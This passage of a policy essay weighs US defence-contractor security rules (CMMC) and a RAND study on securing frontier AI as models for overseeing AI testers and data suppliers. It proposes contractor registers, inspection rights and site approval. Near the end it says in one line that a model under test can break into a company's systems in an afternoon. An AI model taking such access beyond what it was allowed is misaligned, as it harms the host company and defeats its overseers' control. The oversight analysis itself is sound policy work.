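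The US defence department has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its contractors and their suppliers hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. For years a contract clause required them to protect this information, but the department largely accepted their word that they did.

Audits in 2019 found that a sample of contractors hadn't consistently put the required controls in place, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND. The problems included poor handling of known vulnerabilities and a lack of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

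The department now uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its final rule, published in October 2024, sets three levels:

1. Level 1 is for contractors that hold only basic information about a federal contract. They check themselves against 15 requirements every year.
2. Level 2 is for *controlled unclassified information*, which includes the technical drawings. It has 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor every three years.
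3. Level 3 is for the information the department most wants to protect from skilled attackers. It adds 24 requirements, and the department's own staff do the assessment.

CMMC also has a flow-down clause, which covers every subcontractor that will handle the protected information, however far down the chain. Suppose an aircraft maker sends controlled drawings to a machine shop, which sends the finished parts to a coating firm. The machine shop needs Level 2. The coating firm needs it too if it receives the drawings, but not if it receives only the parts. This gives the machine shop a good reason not to pass the drawings on.

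The biggest difference from the EcoHealth grant is timing. NIH relied mainly on reports that arrived after the research, whereas a defence supplier has to show its certification or self-assessment before it gets the contract. But the assessment shows the department only that the company had the right controls at the time, not what it did with a particular drawing.

CMMC began appearing in contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as a requirement for self-assessment. The second phase, in which many new Level 2 contracts require an outside assessment, was due to start a year later. It is too early for good evidence on whether outside assessments have made suppliers more secure. The 2019 audits show that self-assessment was inadequate, which is a good reason to try outside assessment but doesn't prove that it works.

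Outside certification can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanning tools that payment-card companies use to verify security missed known weaknesses. Companies sometimes received certificates despite serious unresolved problems.

Compliance costs burden small suppliers the most. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told researchers and officials that defence security rules, including CMMC, are a significant barrier to federal work. They must pay for the initial changes, then for upgrades, training and repeated assessments, often without their own security team. Some give up defence work altogether. The government offers free advice and training, but suppliers still have to pay for equipment and assessors.

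A flow-down clause that imposed the same requirements on small AI testing firms as on cloud companies could drive the small firms out in the same way.

### What RAND recommends for AI developers

CMMC is only a small part of the RAND study, which compares US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, healthcare and payment cards. Mitch and colleagues conclude that a system of security rules needs a leader with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, independent verification, and enforcement. Fewer companies complied where one of these was weak.

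They use these lessons to sketch three systems for AI:

| System | Who is covered | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Developers of high-risk models, sorted by training compute | Government inspectors and government hacking teams | Fines; a halt to training or deployment |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of authorisation |
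| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors | Loss of certification and publicity |

A fourth option relies on voluntary cooperation with the government. The study doesn't recommend any one option. It concludes that strict legal rules may be justified if policymakers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if they think the danger is smaller. This is sensible, but readers must still decide how serious the danger is, which is the hardest part.

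The three systems barely address contractors. None gives a test contractor or data supplier duties of its own, and none includes a flow-down clause. Under the first system, a developer would list the "compute source" of each model it registers, and developers in the top two tiers would have to look for weaknesses in their "supply chain dependencies". The government's hacking tests could also cover those dependencies.

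This gap is surprising because the defence rules in the comparison exist to protect information after it leaves the government. A developer could meet every requirement on its own premises while its tester left a network open, as Irregular did, or its data supplier installed poisoned software, as Mercor did. The study was meant to secure developers, so its focus on them isn't wrong, but its strongest finding, that companies often don't do what they attest to, applies equally to their suppliers.

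Mitch and colleagues looked mainly at American rules and spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. They also found too little public data to establish which approach produces the best security, so their comparison is better evidence of how these systems fail than of which one to copy.

### A register of contractors and sites

An AI equivalent of the subaward register would list every contractor, subcontractor and site that handles sensitive work, whereas a chip register would cover only the hardware.

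The $25,000 limit wouldn't suit AI development well, because a cheap test can be more dangerous than an expensive labelling project. A better rule would require an entry whenever a model with reduced safeguards leaves the developer, or a supplier receives instructions that would be valuable to a thief. The register would probably have to be confidential, since competitors and hackers could use a public one to choose which supplier to target.

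Private funding makes the register's entries harder to check. NIH made the grant itself, so it could have spotted EcoHealth's omissions in its own files. A regulator has no such files for a contract between two companies. It would have to compare the register with invoices or cloud bills, and would need a legal right to see them.

The entries would also go out of date quickly, because Irregular's pre-release tests take only days, whereas EcoHealth's grant lasted for years. If developers updated the register every quarter, most tests would be over before they were listed, so developers would have to enter each test before it began.

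### A right to inspect records at every level

The Wuhan case shows that a right of inspection is of little use if the records stay with an organisation that later stops cooperating. This problem is easier to avoid in AI testing because the records are digital. A tester can send a copy of each transcript and the network settings to the developer, or to a neutral third party, while the test is running. Anthropic already asks outside testers to commit to a set of practices, and other developers could add a requirement to send these copies to theirs.

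Federal grant rules give the agency and its inspector general access to subrecipients' records, whereas a private AI contract normally gives that right to the developer alone. A regulator could see the records only if the developer passed them on or a law required it. Under a wider right of inspection, a data supplier that hires thousands of freelancers would have to separate work records from the freelancers' personal information, or inspections would create more copies of the kind of data that leaked from Mercor.

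### Approval before work moves to a new site

NIH gets clearance from the State Department before it makes a new award with a foreign component. This is practical for a research project that takes months to plan, but an AI developer may need to move a training run between data centres within hours because some chips have failed. An official who had to approve each move would either delay the work or approve everything.

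Slow approval can also push people towards sites nobody has checked. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use led some agencies to use uncertified services. A regulator could avoid most of this by approving a list of sites in advance and letting the developer move work among them, provided it notifies the regulator immediately. The developer would need fresh approval only for a site that wasn't on the list, or for work more dangerous than the site was approved to handle.

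If a project has no public funding, a government would also need a new legal basis for refusing a site. Export controls provide that basis for some foreign data centres, but they don't cover a risky test in a rented office in California.

### Power to suspend payment

Of these tools, cutting off funding is the hardest to apply to AI development. NIH could cut off the institute's money within days because NIH provided it. Developers pay for most AI work themselves, from revenue and investment. A developer waiting for test results before a release has little reason to stop paying the tester.

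Government purchasing is the main exception. Under RAND's second system, a developer that failed to fix a security problem could lose its authorisation to sell to federal agencies. The government could extend this penalty to contractors with a flow-down clause like CMMC's. But developers could decide federal business wasn't worth the trouble, and Mitch and colleagues expect stricter requirements to make this more likely. For a developer that doesn't need government customers, a regulator would have to rely on fines or a power to halt the work.

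Payment is also too slow a control for an AI test, because a model can break into a company's systems in an afternoon, long before the next invoice arrives.

Payment is more useful for getting records. NIH stopped funding the institute 18 months before it asked for the notebooks. A developer could instead hold back part of a tester's fee until the tester delivers the transcripts and settings.
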